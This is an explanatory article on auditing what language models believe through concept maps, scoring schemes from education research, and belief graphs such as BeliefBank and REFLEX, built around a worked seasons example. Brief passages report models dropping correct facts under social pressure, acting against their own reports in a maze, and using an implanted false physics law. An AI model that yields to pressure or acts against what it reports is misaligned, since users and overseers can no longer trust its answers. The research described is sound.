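# Asking a language model for a map of its beliefs: what concept maps, belief graphs and probes show

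## What a belief map is and what an audit asks of it

A belief map is a network of ideas and labelled links that someone offers as a picture of what a person or a language model holds true. In 1972, education researchers began drawing such maps of children's ideas about science. AI researchers now draw them of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One reason is to audit a model, that is, to find out what it holds true before doctors, teachers or officials rely on it. An auditor can let the model write freely or ask it for a map. The map is shorter and more explicit, but it doesn't necessarily give a better view of what the model holds true, because the model produces both the map and the free writing on request.

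One reason to ask for a map is that free text, meaning ordinary prose with no imposed structure, can be fluent without showing how its ideas are related. Contradictory statements can also go unnoticed when they appear in separate conversations that nobody compares. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but the last two together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that many failures of language models are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing responses across inputs.

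That comparison takes work when the answers are in prose. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a search for contradictions in models' moral views. The models answer three questions about each scenario, and AI agents and human annotators then translate the answers into modal logic, a formal language for what must or may be the case, before the researchers can compare them pair by pair. When researchers ask for a map instead, the model does most of the translation, because it has to label every link. This saves labour, but a labelled link can leave out exceptions that prose would include, as the platypus case also illustrates. When Fierro and colleagues asked the same model for a step-by-step explanation, it wrote that platypuses are mammals even though they lack some of the usual features. A link from "mammals" to "eggs" with the label "do not lay" has no room for that exception, so the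 contradiction may be partly due to the format of the questions.

An auditor should also not expect a leading model to contradict itself when asked the same question several times. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models, the most capable ones, rarely do this, though models finetuned, or trained further, on narrow data often do. The platypus clash is between answers to different questions, and a map is more useful for finding clashes of that kind.

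### The parts of a map

The concept map, the educational form of belief map, came out of the same trouble with prose. *The Theory Underlying Concept Maps and How to Construct Them* (Novak and Cañas, 2006) recounts that Joseph Novak's group at Cornell University interviewed many children to follow how their grasp of science changed, but found it hard to pick out specific changes from the transcripts. So the group began to redraw what the children knew as diagrams. Novak and Cañas define a concept as a "perceived regularity in events or objects", or in records of them, that has a label, usually a word or two, such as "day length". Linking words on the line between two concepts describe how they relate. Together, the two concepts and the linking words form a proposition, a statement that can be true or false. People normally draw a concept map to answer one stated question and put the most general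 concepts at the top.

Most of the meaning in a belief map is in its linking words. A mapmaker who draws a line between "axial tilt" and "seasons" claims almost nothing until they label it "causes". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a parallel point about looking inside AI systems. If a researcher finds that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and the researcher can't tell which from a list of concepts.

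To store a proposition in a database, computer scientists write it as a triple: subject, predicate, object. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) uses this form for the knowledge it extracts from models.

### A map of the seasons

The cause of the seasons is a good test case because educated people often get it wrong. Novak and Cañas cite a Harvard project whose staff asked 23 of the university's graduates, alumni and faculty to explain it, and 21 could not. One of the 21 had recently taken a course on the physics of planetary motion and still believed that Earth moves closer to the Sun in summer. Novak and Cañas trace the mistake to people's experience of fires and lamps, which are hotter up close. They say the correct explanation needs only eleven concepts, properly arranged.

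Suppose that an auditor asks a model to map why Earth has seasons. The map below is invented for illustration, and no actual model produced it. It has five propositions:

- (axial tilt, changes, sunlight angle)
- (axial tilt, changes, day length)
- (sunlight angle, causes, seasons)
- (day length, contributes to, seasons)
- (Earth-Sun distance, causes, seasons)

The four propositions about tilt, sunlight and day length are correct. Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half of every orbit, when sunlight strikes the ground more directly and days are longer. The proposition about distance is the Harvard mistake. Earth is slightly closer to the Sun during winter in Massachusetts.

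The auditor now asks the same model directly whether the northern and southern hemispheres have summer at the same time, and it correctly answers no. This answer conflicts with the distance link. At any moment the whole planet is at practically the same distance from the Sun, so if distance caused the seasons, both hemispheres would have summer at the same time.

The map alone would not have exposed the problem. Its five propositions are consistent with one another, since an effect can have several causes. They conflict with the answer about the hemispheres only if we add a premise that is not on the map. A model could consistently hold both the propositions and the answer if it also believed that the tilt brings one hemisphere much nearer to the Sun than the other, so the auditor would have to ask about that too.

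### What "belief" means for a model

In an audit, a belief can mean a stable tendency to treat a statement as true across questions and tasks. This includes asserting the statement, drawing conclusions from it and acting on it, so a single answer is weak evidence of a belief.

Researchers use different criteria for treating a statement as a model's belief. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, check that a model presents the statement as true, can give reasons for it and draws further inferences from it, but they leave open whether models really have beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ask for more: the model should use the statement in related tasks, keep to it under challenge, and represent it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge. The conversations that Sokol and colleagues ran show how hard it is for a belief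 to count as "stable". Some models first rejected the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, then accepted it after the user established that they were friends and that friends trust each other. Some newer models resisted longer, but none of the facts tested held up in every conversation.

People disagree about what counts as a belief. Chalmers notes that beliefs are usually understood as mental states, so it is controversial to say that an AI system has any. Others say that a system has a belief if and only if attributing that belief to it helps to predict what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turns this view into a statistical test. People also disagree about whether models know anything. In the 2024 survey by Fierro and colleagues, 54% of philosophers said that the models of the time did not know anything and 11% said that they did, while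 computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. An auditor can use the definition above without settling these disputes, but a stricter definition would yield fewer beliefs from the same answers.

### True of the world, true of the model, and in use

An auditor might want to know whether the seasons map accurately describes the world, whether it accurately describes the model's beliefs, or whether the model uses it. Each question needs different evidence.

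An auditor can check whether the map is true of the world by comparing it with established astronomy. Four propositions are true and one is false. This check is the easiest to run, but it reveals the least about the model, because a map copied from a textbook would pass it perfectly.

The map is true of the model if each proposition matches something the model tends to treat as true elsewhere, even if the proposition itself is false. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) presents a tool that builds browsable databases from a model's own statements and deliberately keeps false beliefs, because its purpose is to show what the model believes. If the model in the example really does believe that distance causes the seasons, the map is right to include the link, and an auditor who deleted it as an error would lose the map's most useful finding. *GPTKB Studio* treats the output as a lower bound on what the model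 believes, partly because the wording of a prompt affects what the model states. A link missing from a map is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the belief.

The answer about the hemispheres is evidence against the distance link being a belief, but it doesn't rule that out. The model may have written the link only because texts about the seasons often mention distance, or it may hold the distance idea in some settings and the fact about the hemispheres in others. In the second case, the map would be accurate even though it contradicts itself, because the model's beliefs do too. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not fully obey the probability axioms. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, in a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, described the world views of earlier language models as only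 partly coherent, often with blatant inconsistencies. To choose between the two explanations, the auditor could ask the model what would happen to the seasons if Earth's orbit were a perfect circle. A model that holds the distance idea should answer that they would weaken or vanish.

An auditor can also test which propositions the model uses in a task. Suppose the auditor asks it to write a program that estimates how much sunlight reaches a roof in Boston each month. A program that works from sunlight angle and day length uses the true propositions, while one that makes January the sunniest month because Earth is then nearest the Sun uses the false one. The same test would not distinguish the two explanations in Sydney, where both predict a bright January.

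The working definition of belief includes use, so there is no sharp line between a map that is true of the model and a map that the model uses. They differ in scope, because a belief is a tendency across many tasks and an auditor may still need to know whether it governs a particular one. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text. In three cases the model chose a direction that its own reports correctly described as blocked by a wall. An auditor who had read only the reports would have expected a different move. These cases illustrate the gap but are too few to measure it, and the reports came from queries separate from the run in which the model chose its move.

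The opposite mismatch can also occur. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on invented documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance (in reality it weakens with the square). The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, but called it false when they asked it to critique a text that stated it. If they had asked this model for a map of gravity, the law it included might well have depended on whether the prompt resembled a physics problem or a request to find errors.

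Another reason a map's links can mislead about how a model uses its beliefs is that they may describe the world rather than the model's reasoning. For example, "Sunlight angle causes seasons" is a claim about the planet, and it doesn't show that the model's view of the seasons rests on its view of sunlight. Chalmers describes an ideal record, which he calls thought logging, that would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other such attitudes over time. An extended version would add support links wherever one attitude played a substantial part in forming another. This extended version is closer to what an auditor wants, but nobody can yet produce it broadly or reliably.

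### Judging the evidence

Testing specialists judge a measurement by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistent the results are across raters, occasions and versions of the task. Validity is how well the measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. If the auditor requests the seasons map ten times and the distance link appears every time, the map is reliable in that respect, but the model may only be repeating a common phrase. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the standard rule from human testing to language models, that high reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it. Validity also depends on the conclusion being drawn, so the same map could be good evidence of what the model will tell a pupil but poor evidence of how it will write the program for the Boston roof.

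Researchers have developed four ways to study a language model's beliefs. The first is to score the model's map as a teacher would score a pupil's. The second is to assemble a map from the model's answers, either as a network of true-or-false verdicts or as a database of triples. The third, more direct approach is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a property, such as the truth of a statement, from the model's internal activity. The fourth is to use many of the model's answers and choices to infer a latent belief, which is a degree of belief that nobody observes directly.

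Three points remain in dispute. The first is whether a model asked twice would produce the same map. If the distance link appears in one map but not the next, an auditor can't tell from either map alone what the model believes. The second is whether a map reveals more than free text does, since a few well-chosen questions about the hemispheres might have found the same fault. The third is whether a correct map shows understanding. If the model had left out the distance link, its map would have had no errors, but the auditor still wouldn't know how the model would write the program.

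## The case for concept maps in education and how they are scored

Education researchers first drew concept maps to track what children were learning, and later developed ways to score them. An auditor can treat a language model like a pupil and use both the maps and the scoring methods. The argument for this is that knowledge lies partly in how a person connects ideas, and separate answers can leave those connections out.

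### Why organisation matters

The theory behind concept maps comes from the psychologist David Ausubel, who distinguished meaningful learning from rote learning in the 1960s. As Novak and Cañas explain it, a meaningful learner ties new ideas to ideas they already hold, while a rote learner memorises words with little or no connection to what they know. Meaningful learning needs clear material, relevant prior knowledge and a learner who chooses to make the connections. Novak and Cañas add that people soon forget what they learn by rote unless they rehearse it, and that rote learning leaves faulty ideas in place. A pupil could memorise the sentence "the tilt of Earth's axis causes the seasons" and still believe that summer comes when Earth is nearest the Sun. A test that asks for the sentence would miss this mistake, but a concept map might reveal it because the pupil has to decide how to connect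 the Sun to the other ideas.

Ausubel also held that memory is hierarchical, meaning that people file new ideas under broader ones. As they learn, they add branches, divide old ones more finely and notice connections between them. This is why Novak put general concepts at the top of a concept map. He also highly valued cross-links, which join separate branches. Novak considered assessment a basic part of education. In *Learning, Creating, and Using Knowledge* (2010), he recounts that he took four "commonplaces" of education from Joseph Schwab and added evaluation as a fifth.

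Other researchers make concept maps without a hierarchy. Shavelson, Lang and Lewin (1994), in *On Concept Maps as Potential "Authentic" Assessments in Science*, trace their approach to James Deese's work on association in the 1960s, which treats memory as a network. On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts, so a map doesn't need one concept at the top.

The best-known evidence that organisation separates experts from novices comes from physics. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight experts (advanced doctoral students) and eight novices (undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics) to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but for different reasons. Seven of the eight novices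 paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved with conservation of energy. The experts also took longer, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30 for the novices, perhaps because they had to work out which law applied. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, credits the paper with prompting many follow-up studies in physics and other fields.

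Chi and colleagues also drew diagrams of what people knew. They gave two experts and two novices three minutes to talk about each of 20 labels, such as "inclined plane", and drew networks from one expert's and one novice's answers on inclined planes. The novice's network was full of angles, masses and friction, and conservation of energy came up only at the end. The expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy and explained when each applies. Both networks contain conservation of energy, so a scorer who only counted ideas would have given both speakers credit for it. The difference was clearer when Chi and colleagues rewrote the same answers as if-then rules, which showed that the experts treated conservation of energy as something to apply, while the novice treated it as one more feature of the problem.

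If expertise lies in organisation, an ordinary exam mark leaves out much of it. Johnson and Goldsmith (1992), in *Structural Assessment of Knowledge and Skill*, point out that a percentage of correct answers treats knowledge as a list of independent facts. This is a poor model of a complex subject, though it may be fine for the capitals of the fifty US states. They conclude that a valid test must measure how a person relates the important concepts to one another. Concept maps do this fairly directly, and a teacher can collect them from a whole class at once, unlike interviews.

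### A map test has three parts

Ruiz-Primo and Shavelson (1996), in *Problems and Issues in the Use of Concept Maps in Science Assessment*, analyse a map-based test as a combination of a task, a response format and a scoring system. The task is what the mapmaker has to do. The response format covers how they answer, for example on paper or aloud, and who draws the map. The scoring system is how the map is evaluated. Changing any of the three makes a different test, which may give a different result for the same person.

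Concept map tests can take many forms. Shavelson and colleagues found seven yes-or-no choices in the tasks alone, such as whether the mapmaker is given the concepts or must supply them, which gives 2⁷ or 128 versions. Ruiz-Primo, Shavelson and Schultz (1997), in *On the Validity of Concept Map-Base Assessment Interpretations*, list six kinds of task and eight optional constraints, or about 1,500 possible combinations. Researchers have nevertheless treated the results as measures of the same thing, the structure of a person's knowledge. Shavelson and colleagues thought the field needed a better theory of memory to decide which versions to prefer.

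The mistake about distance in the previous section's seasons map shows why the task matters. If an auditor supplies a list of concepts that omits "Earth-Sun distance", the mistake can't appear on the map, but if the list includes it, the model may connect it to something merely because it is there. In one set of classroom instructions, Richard White and Richard Gunstone partly deal with this by telling pupils to put aside any term they don't know or don't think is related to the others. Ruiz-Primo (2000), in *On the Use of Concept Maps as an Assessment Tool in Science*, calls the amount of control the tester keeps "directedness". In the most directed tasks, the tester draws the whole map and the student only fills in blanks, where a blank label between "Earth-Sun distance" and "seasons" would encourage the mistake.

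An example from Connecticut, where pupils wrote essays and trained teachers turned them into maps, shows the effect of the response format. One pupil wrote that plants need solar energy, water and minerals, that chlorophyll gives a plant its colour, and that plants grow towards the sun. The map, as Shavelson and colleagues reproduce it, changes "solar energy" to "light energy" and "chlorophyll" to a photosynthetic pigment, and leaves out the idea about growing towards the sun. The map is therefore partly the teacher's work. An auditor who used one model to turn another model's prose into a map would have the same problem.

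### Points and grades for propositions

Novak and his co-author Bob Gowin published the most detailed scoring system in their 1984 book *Learning How to Learn*. Shavelson and colleagues reproduce its rules:

- 1 point for each valid and meaningful proposition
- 5 points for each valid level of the hierarchy
- 10 points for each cross-link that is both valid and significant, or 2 points if it is valid but doesn't bring separate sets of ideas together
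- 1 point for each valid example

A teacher can also score an expert's map by the same rules and express the pupil's total as a percentage of the expert's. A pupil who scores higher than the expert gets more than 100%.

The seasons map earns 4 points for its four valid propositions. Its hierarchy score depends on how the rater interprets the rule that each concept must be more specific than the one above it. Sunlight angle isn't a more specific kind of axial tilt, so a strict rater would award no hierarchy points, leaving the total at 4. A lenient rater might count the steps from tilt to sunlight and from sunlight to seasons as two levels and add 10 points, for a total of 14. The mistake about distance neither earns nor loses points, though some other scoring systems deduct points for wrong links.

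The large reward for cross-links follows from Ausubel's theory, since a good cross-link suggests that the learner has joined two areas of knowledge. Novak and Gowin warned that people can invent a link between almost any two concepts, so raters have to judge which links matter. The points for hierarchy are harder to defend. In a strict hierarchy each concept has only one concept directly above it, but Ruiz-Primo and colleagues expect people who know a subject well to draw more tangled maps. One of their experts drew a map of ions, molecules and compounds that had three starting points and ten concepts with more than one incoming arrow.

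A different approach ignores the shape of the map and grades each proposition for quality. Ruiz-Primo and colleagues use a five-step scale and illustrate it with possible links between acids and compounds:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Complete, correct and shows deep understanding | Compounds that give off H⁺ (hydrogen ions) in water are acids |
| 3 | Complete and correct | Acids are examples of compounds |
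| 2 | Correct but incomplete | Compounds form acids |
| 1 | True, but shows no understanding of the relation | Acid is a different concept from compound |
| 0 | Wrong | Acids are made of compounds |

The sum of the grades is the map's proposition accuracy. The maximum is normally four times the number of links on a criterion map, the expert map used as the standard. For the seasons map, a rater might give 3 to each of the two links from axial tilt, 3 to "sunlight angle causes seasons", 2 to the vaguer "day length contributes to seasons" and 0 to the mistaken distance link, which again does not lower the total. That makes 11 out of a possible 24 if the criterion map has six links. A rater who thought "changes" was too vague might give the two tilt links 2 each, for a total of 9.

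This method can also give credit for links that are true but uninformative. When Ruiz-Primo and her colleagues let students choose their own concepts for a map of ions, molecules and compounds, some chose "chemistry" and wrote links such as "compounds is a concept in chemistry". These links were accurate and raised the students' scores, but they revealed little about what the students knew of the topic. A language model could raise its score in the same way by producing many such links.

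### Convergence and salience

Two simpler scores turn the number of valid propositions into a proportion. Convergence measures how much of the criterion map appears on the mapmaker's map. Salience measures how much of what the mapmaker drew is valid:

Convergence = valid propositions that match the criterion map ÷ all propositions on the criterion map

Salience = valid propositions on the mapmaker's map ÷ all propositions on that map

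Computer scientists use nearly the same pair of measures under the names recall and precision.

Suppose the criterion map for the seasons has six propositions. These include the four correct propositions on the model's map, plus two that the model's map lacks: (Earth, orbits, Sun) and (Earth's axis, keeps its direction during, orbit). The model's map has a convergence of 4/6, or 0.67, and a salience of 4/5, or 0.80.

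The choice of score makes a large difference. Ruiz-Primo and colleagues had 12 high school students map the structure of the atom under one set of instructions. Their average convergence was 0.51, meaning they produced about half of the expected propositions. Their average salience was 0.76, meaning about three-quarters of the propositions they wrote were valid. Neither figure alone describes what the students knew. On proposition accuracy, the same maps averaged about 37 points out of 100.

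Very different maps can also get the same score. The following maps are all invented, and the same six-proposition criterion map is the standard for each:

| Map | Convergence | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct links and the distance mistake | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The same four links and a wrong figure for the tilt | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The same four links and no mistake | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| One correct link and nothing else | 0.17 | 1.00 |
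| All six correct links and six wrong ones | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first two maps have identical scores, but one contains a much more serious mistake. A model that puts the tilt at 32 degrees instead of about 23 can still explain the seasons. A model that attributes them to distance from the sun has a rival explanation, which implies that summer comes everywhere at once. An auditor can't tell from either score which kind of mistake a map contains. Convergence doesn't count mistakes, so a model can raise it by writing down everything that might be relevant. Salience does count them, but a model can get a perfect score by offering only one safe link.

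The scores don't show which correct links are missing either. The model left out two, which explain why each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for only half the year. If it had included these and left out the two about day length, its convergence would still have been 0.67. Counting links this way brings back the weakness that Johnson and Goldsmith saw in exam marks, because it treats each proposition as an independent fact.

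### Comparing whole networks

Other researchers ask people how closely related pairs of concepts are and build a network from the answers, instead of having people draw a map. Trumpower, Sharara and Goldsmith (2010) describe the usual procedure in *Specificity of Structural Assessment of Knowledge*. A person rates every possible pair from a list of concepts on a scale such as 1 to 5. A list of *n* concepts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 concepts need 66 ratings. An algorithm called Pathfinder treats higher ratings as shorter distances and keeps a direct link between two concepts only if that link is shorter than any route through other concepts.

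For example, suppose a model rates axial tilt and sunlight angle at 5, sunlight angle and seasons at 5, and axial tilt and seasons at 3. If distance is 6 minus the rating, the direct route from tilt to seasons has length 3, and the route through sunlight angle has length 1 + 1 = 2. Pathfinder therefore drops the direct link and keeps the other two. The result depends on how the ratings compare with one another, so no single rating is right or wrong.

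The simplest way to compare two such networks is to divide the number of links they share by the number of links that appear in either. If we ignore the labels, the model's seasons map and the criterion map share four links out of seven, a similarity of 0.57. Unlike convergence, this measure penalises the distance mistake, because the extra link makes the total larger. Johnson and Goldsmith prefer to score each concept separately and then average the scores. If a student connects a concept to three others and the expert connects it to only two of those three, the score for that concept is 2/3.

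These measures also don't show which link is at fault. Trumpower and colleagues imagine two students of research design whose networks each lack one of an expert's seven links. The first student hasn't connected counterbalancing (varying the order of conditions) with experiments in which each participant goes through every condition. The second hasn't connected random assignment with experiments that compare separate groups. Both score 6/7, or 0.86, but they would probably make different mistakes when designing experiments.

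Specific links can be more informative than the total score. Trumpower and colleagues describe an earlier study that used a riddle in which a man asks a bartender for a glass of water, the bartender points a shotgun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. The solution is that the man had hiccups. Researchers built Pathfinder networks from participants' ratings of 14 relevant concepts. The network of those who solved the riddle linked "remedy" to both "glass of water" and "surprise", and "surprise" to "shotgun". The network of those who didn't solve it had none of these links.

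Ratings have one advantage over drawn maps for an audit. Trumpower and colleagues argue that people can't easily foresee what network their ratings will produce, so they are less likely to tidy it up. A language model might be able to predict the network, but an auditor could make this harder by asking for each rating in a separate conversation. But the links have no labels. A high rating for distance and seasons could reflect a belief that distance from the sun causes the seasons, or training on many texts explaining that it doesn't.

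### Whose map sets the standard

Convergence and network similarity both depend on an expert's map, called a criterion map. Ruiz-Primo describes a careful way to make one. A panel of subject experts, teachers and researchers first agrees on the key concepts, and each member draws a map of them. The researchers keep the links that appear on at least 80% of the maps, and the panel then discusses the result until it reaches consensus. In the chemistry study by Ruiz-Primo and colleagues, 17 concepts allowed 136 links. The criterion map for atomic structure included 25 of these, and the one for ions, molecules and compounds included 44.

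The procedure assumes that experts can agree on how a subject is organised, but their maps vary a good deal. Trumpower and colleagues suggest that much of the variation is random error, and cite research showing that the average of several experts' ratings makes a better standard than any one expert's. Ruiz-Primo and colleagues think that experts also differ because each has a personal way of thinking about the subject. If so, averaging would remove some legitimate views along with the error, and a model that shared a minority view would lose marks for it. The evidence for averaging doesn't settle this, because "better" in this research usually means better at predicting students' exam results.

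The criterion map also depends on what the mapmaker should know. For pupils, the course sets that standard, and Ruiz-Primo and colleagues chose links that students could reasonably know at that point in their chemistry class. A language model has no syllabus to set that standard. The seasons map scores 0.67 against six propositions, but Novak and Cañas say that a full explanation needs eleven concepts, which take at least ten links to connect. If the criterion map had ten links, including the model's four correct ones, the same map's convergence would fall to 0.40.

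Johnson and Goldsmith propose a score called coherence, which needs no expert. It tests whether a person's ratings fit together. If someone rates tilt as close to sunlight angle, and sunlight angle as close to seasons, they should also rate tilt as fairly close to seasons. Johnson and Goldsmith use the neighbours that two concepts share to estimate how close the pair should be, then correlate these estimates with the actual ratings. Coherence rises with expertise, from beginners to professors. The score would be useful for auditing a subject on which experts disagree. However, a model that consistently but wrongly explained the seasons by Earth's distance from the sun could be as coherent as an astronomer.

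A deeper problem for an auditor is that agreement with an expert measures correctness. A teacher wants to know how close a pupil is to the expert's view, so mistakes should lower the score. In an audit, a map that omits a false belief the model holds gets a higher salience score, even though it describes the model's beliefs less accurately.

White and Gunstone recommend reading maps for an impression of what the pupil understands, and not scoring them at all. An auditor with thousands of maps may need something more systematic. Ruiz-Primo and colleagues compiled an inventory of the propositions on all the maps in their study, including wrong ones, and graded each one before calculating any totals. An auditor could keep such an inventory as the main result. It would list the distance link with a grade of 0, and the auditor could then test whether the model relies on that link elsewhere.

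## The case for building a belief graph from a model's own judgements

A belief graph is a network of statements that a model has judged true or false, with rules linking the judgements. An auditor can find a fault in the graph without comparing it to an expert's map. If two judgements break a rule, either a judgement or the rule is wrong, even if nobody yet knows which.

The case for building such a graph starts from the view that a single answer is not enough to count as a belief. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reports an exchange in which a question-answering system answered that oxygen is colourless and then that it is blue. The system also answered that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. An auditor who had asked only the first question would have credited the system with a correct belief. For a system to believe that eagles are birds,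 Kassner and colleagues expect it to give the same answer when the question is reworded and to answer correctly about what follows, for example that eagles lay eggs. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) similarly uses answers about neighbouring facts to estimate whether a belief is structured.

### BeliefBank

BeliefBank stores a language model's judgements outside the model. Each belief has a sentence, a label and a strength, which is the model's confidence in its answer. An example is ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). Rules, which Kassner and colleagues call constraints, have weights that give the penalty for breaking them. The rule "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" might have a weight of 0.8.

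To measure how well the beliefs fit together, Kassner and colleagues count only the applicable constraints, meaning those whose "if" part the system believes:

τ = applicable constraints whose "then" part the system does not believe ÷ all applicable constraints

Consistency = 1 − τ

For example, suppose an auditor has four rules about the seasons, and the model believes the "if" part of three. It accepts the conclusions of two of those. The third rule is that if Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, both hemispheres have summer at the same time, and the model denies that they do. Then τ is 1/3 and consistency is 0.67. The fourth rule doesn't count because the model doesn't believe its "if" part, so a model that called every statement false would never break a rule of this kind.

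The experiment used Macaw, a question-answering model that is small by current standards. Macaw judged 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, and the researchers supplied 2,612 constraints drawn mostly from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. They tried two ways of improving the stored beliefs. One was a constraint solver, a program that looks for the set of true/false labels with the lowest total penalty. It also treats the model's answers as constraints, so changing a more confident answer adds a larger penalty. The other was feedback, in which the system includes three of the model's earlier answers with each new question. For example, Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but corrected this when the question included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish.

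| | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw's raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With relevant feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the constraint solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

F1 combines recall and precision, which are close to convergence and salience respectively. Macaw recognised about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it called true were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Many of its contradictions may therefore come from a tendency to answer yes, and an auditor who read each one as a conflict between two beliefs would be overinterpreting the answers.

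The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled some of the statements by hand and used the constraints to work out the other labels. A solver that applies the same constraints to the model's answers will push them towards those labels.

The solver could also introduce errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked those features to cats, and together they outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". Feedback could also spread mistakes. When given its own wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw stopped answering that a poodle is a dog.

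For an audit, the main weakness is that people supplied the rules. If the model's answers break a constraint, they conflict with ConceptNet but not necessarily with the model's other beliefs, which may not include the rule. Kassner and colleagues suggested getting the rules from the model as well, at the risk of adding noise.

### REFLEX

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) took up that suggestion with a system called REFLEX. It turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle". The model then has to produce premises that would together imply the statement, in this case "heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "melting will result in a puddle".

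A model can write a premise that it would not judge to be true, so REFLEX asks the model whether each premise is true and, separately, whether the premises imply the statement. It records the model's confidence in both cases. It also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the pair is true. REFLEX repeats this process for the premises and negations down to a fixed depth, producing graphs that average more than 350 statements per question. The final rules require at least one answer option to be right and, less strictly, no more than one.

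In the ice example, the model accepted both premises and agreed that they imply a puddle, yet it judged "heating ice will leave a puddle" to be false. Asking only about the puddle would have revealed the wrong answer, but the graph also shows that the model's other judgements were enough to reach the right one.

To resolve such conflicts, REFLEX represents the network as a factor graph, a standard structure for finding the most probable combination of values when the values constrain one another. Contradicting a judgement adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in that judgement, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The solver finds the combination of labels with the lowest total penalty.

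The seasons example shows how this works. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the model judges "Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons" to be true with confidence 0.6, and "both hemispheres have summer at the same time" to be false with confidence 0.95. It accepts the rule that the first implies the second with weight 0.9. There are four possible combinations:

| Distance causes the seasons | Summers coincide | What the solver gives up | Cost |
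|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | The rule | 0.90 |
| False | False | The distance claim | 0.60 |
| True | True | The denial that summers coincide | 0.95 |
| False | True | Both judgements | 1.55 |

Dropping the distance claim is the repair with the lowest penalty, but not by a decisive margin. In a factor graph, the probability of each combination is proportional to *e* raised to the power of minus its penalty, so this repair has a probability of about 35%, compared with 26% for keeping both judgements and breaking the rule.

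Adding one belief and one rule can change the result. Suppose the model also believes, with confidence 0.9, that things are hotter when they are closer to a heat source, and gives a weight of 0.5 to the rule that this makes distance the cause of the seasons. Dropping the distance claim now breaks that rule as well, for a total penalty of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Breaking the original rule has the smallest penalty, 0.9, so the mistake remains, much as the rat became a cat. The original rule's weight also matters. A model that thinks the tilt brings one hemisphere much nearer to the Sun should give that rule a low weight, and then its two judgements barely conflict.

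The penalties are also only as reliable as the confidence scores they are based on. The raw scores from REFLEX's model were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the researchers rescaled them with settings tuned on practice questions. Rescaling them differently could change the repair.

On three sets of science questions, the repairs raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set, 74.0% to 75.0% on another and 80.2% to 80.0% on the third. The contrast with BeliefBank makes sense, because here the model supplied the rules and the answer key was not derived from them.

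Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a necessary rule. Asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, the system answered a lung instead of the liver, because the graph had no rule that a person can live with one lung. In another 30% or so, the model held a false belief that the other statements didn't outweigh. About 10% involved bad rules that the model endorsed. Under one such rule, "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement" together imply that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

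### Whose beliefs the repaired graph describes

After the repair, the seasons graph no longer contains the mistake that the auditor was looking for. But REFLEX doesn't change the model itself, so a pupil who asks it about summer might still be told that Earth is closer to the Sun. The main objection to using repaired graphs in an audit is that they describe an improved system rather than the model the auditor wanted to know about.

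The 2021 paper by Kassner and colleagues attributes the beliefs in BeliefBank to the "overall system". The 2023 paper says REFLEX's explanations are faithful to the overall system's reasoning but makes no claim about how the language model reasons internally. Peter Clark, who worked on both papers, spoke at the Santa Fe Institute of adding a "cognitive layer" on top of the model. If a hospital planned to use the model and the solver together, the repaired graph would be the right thing to audit.

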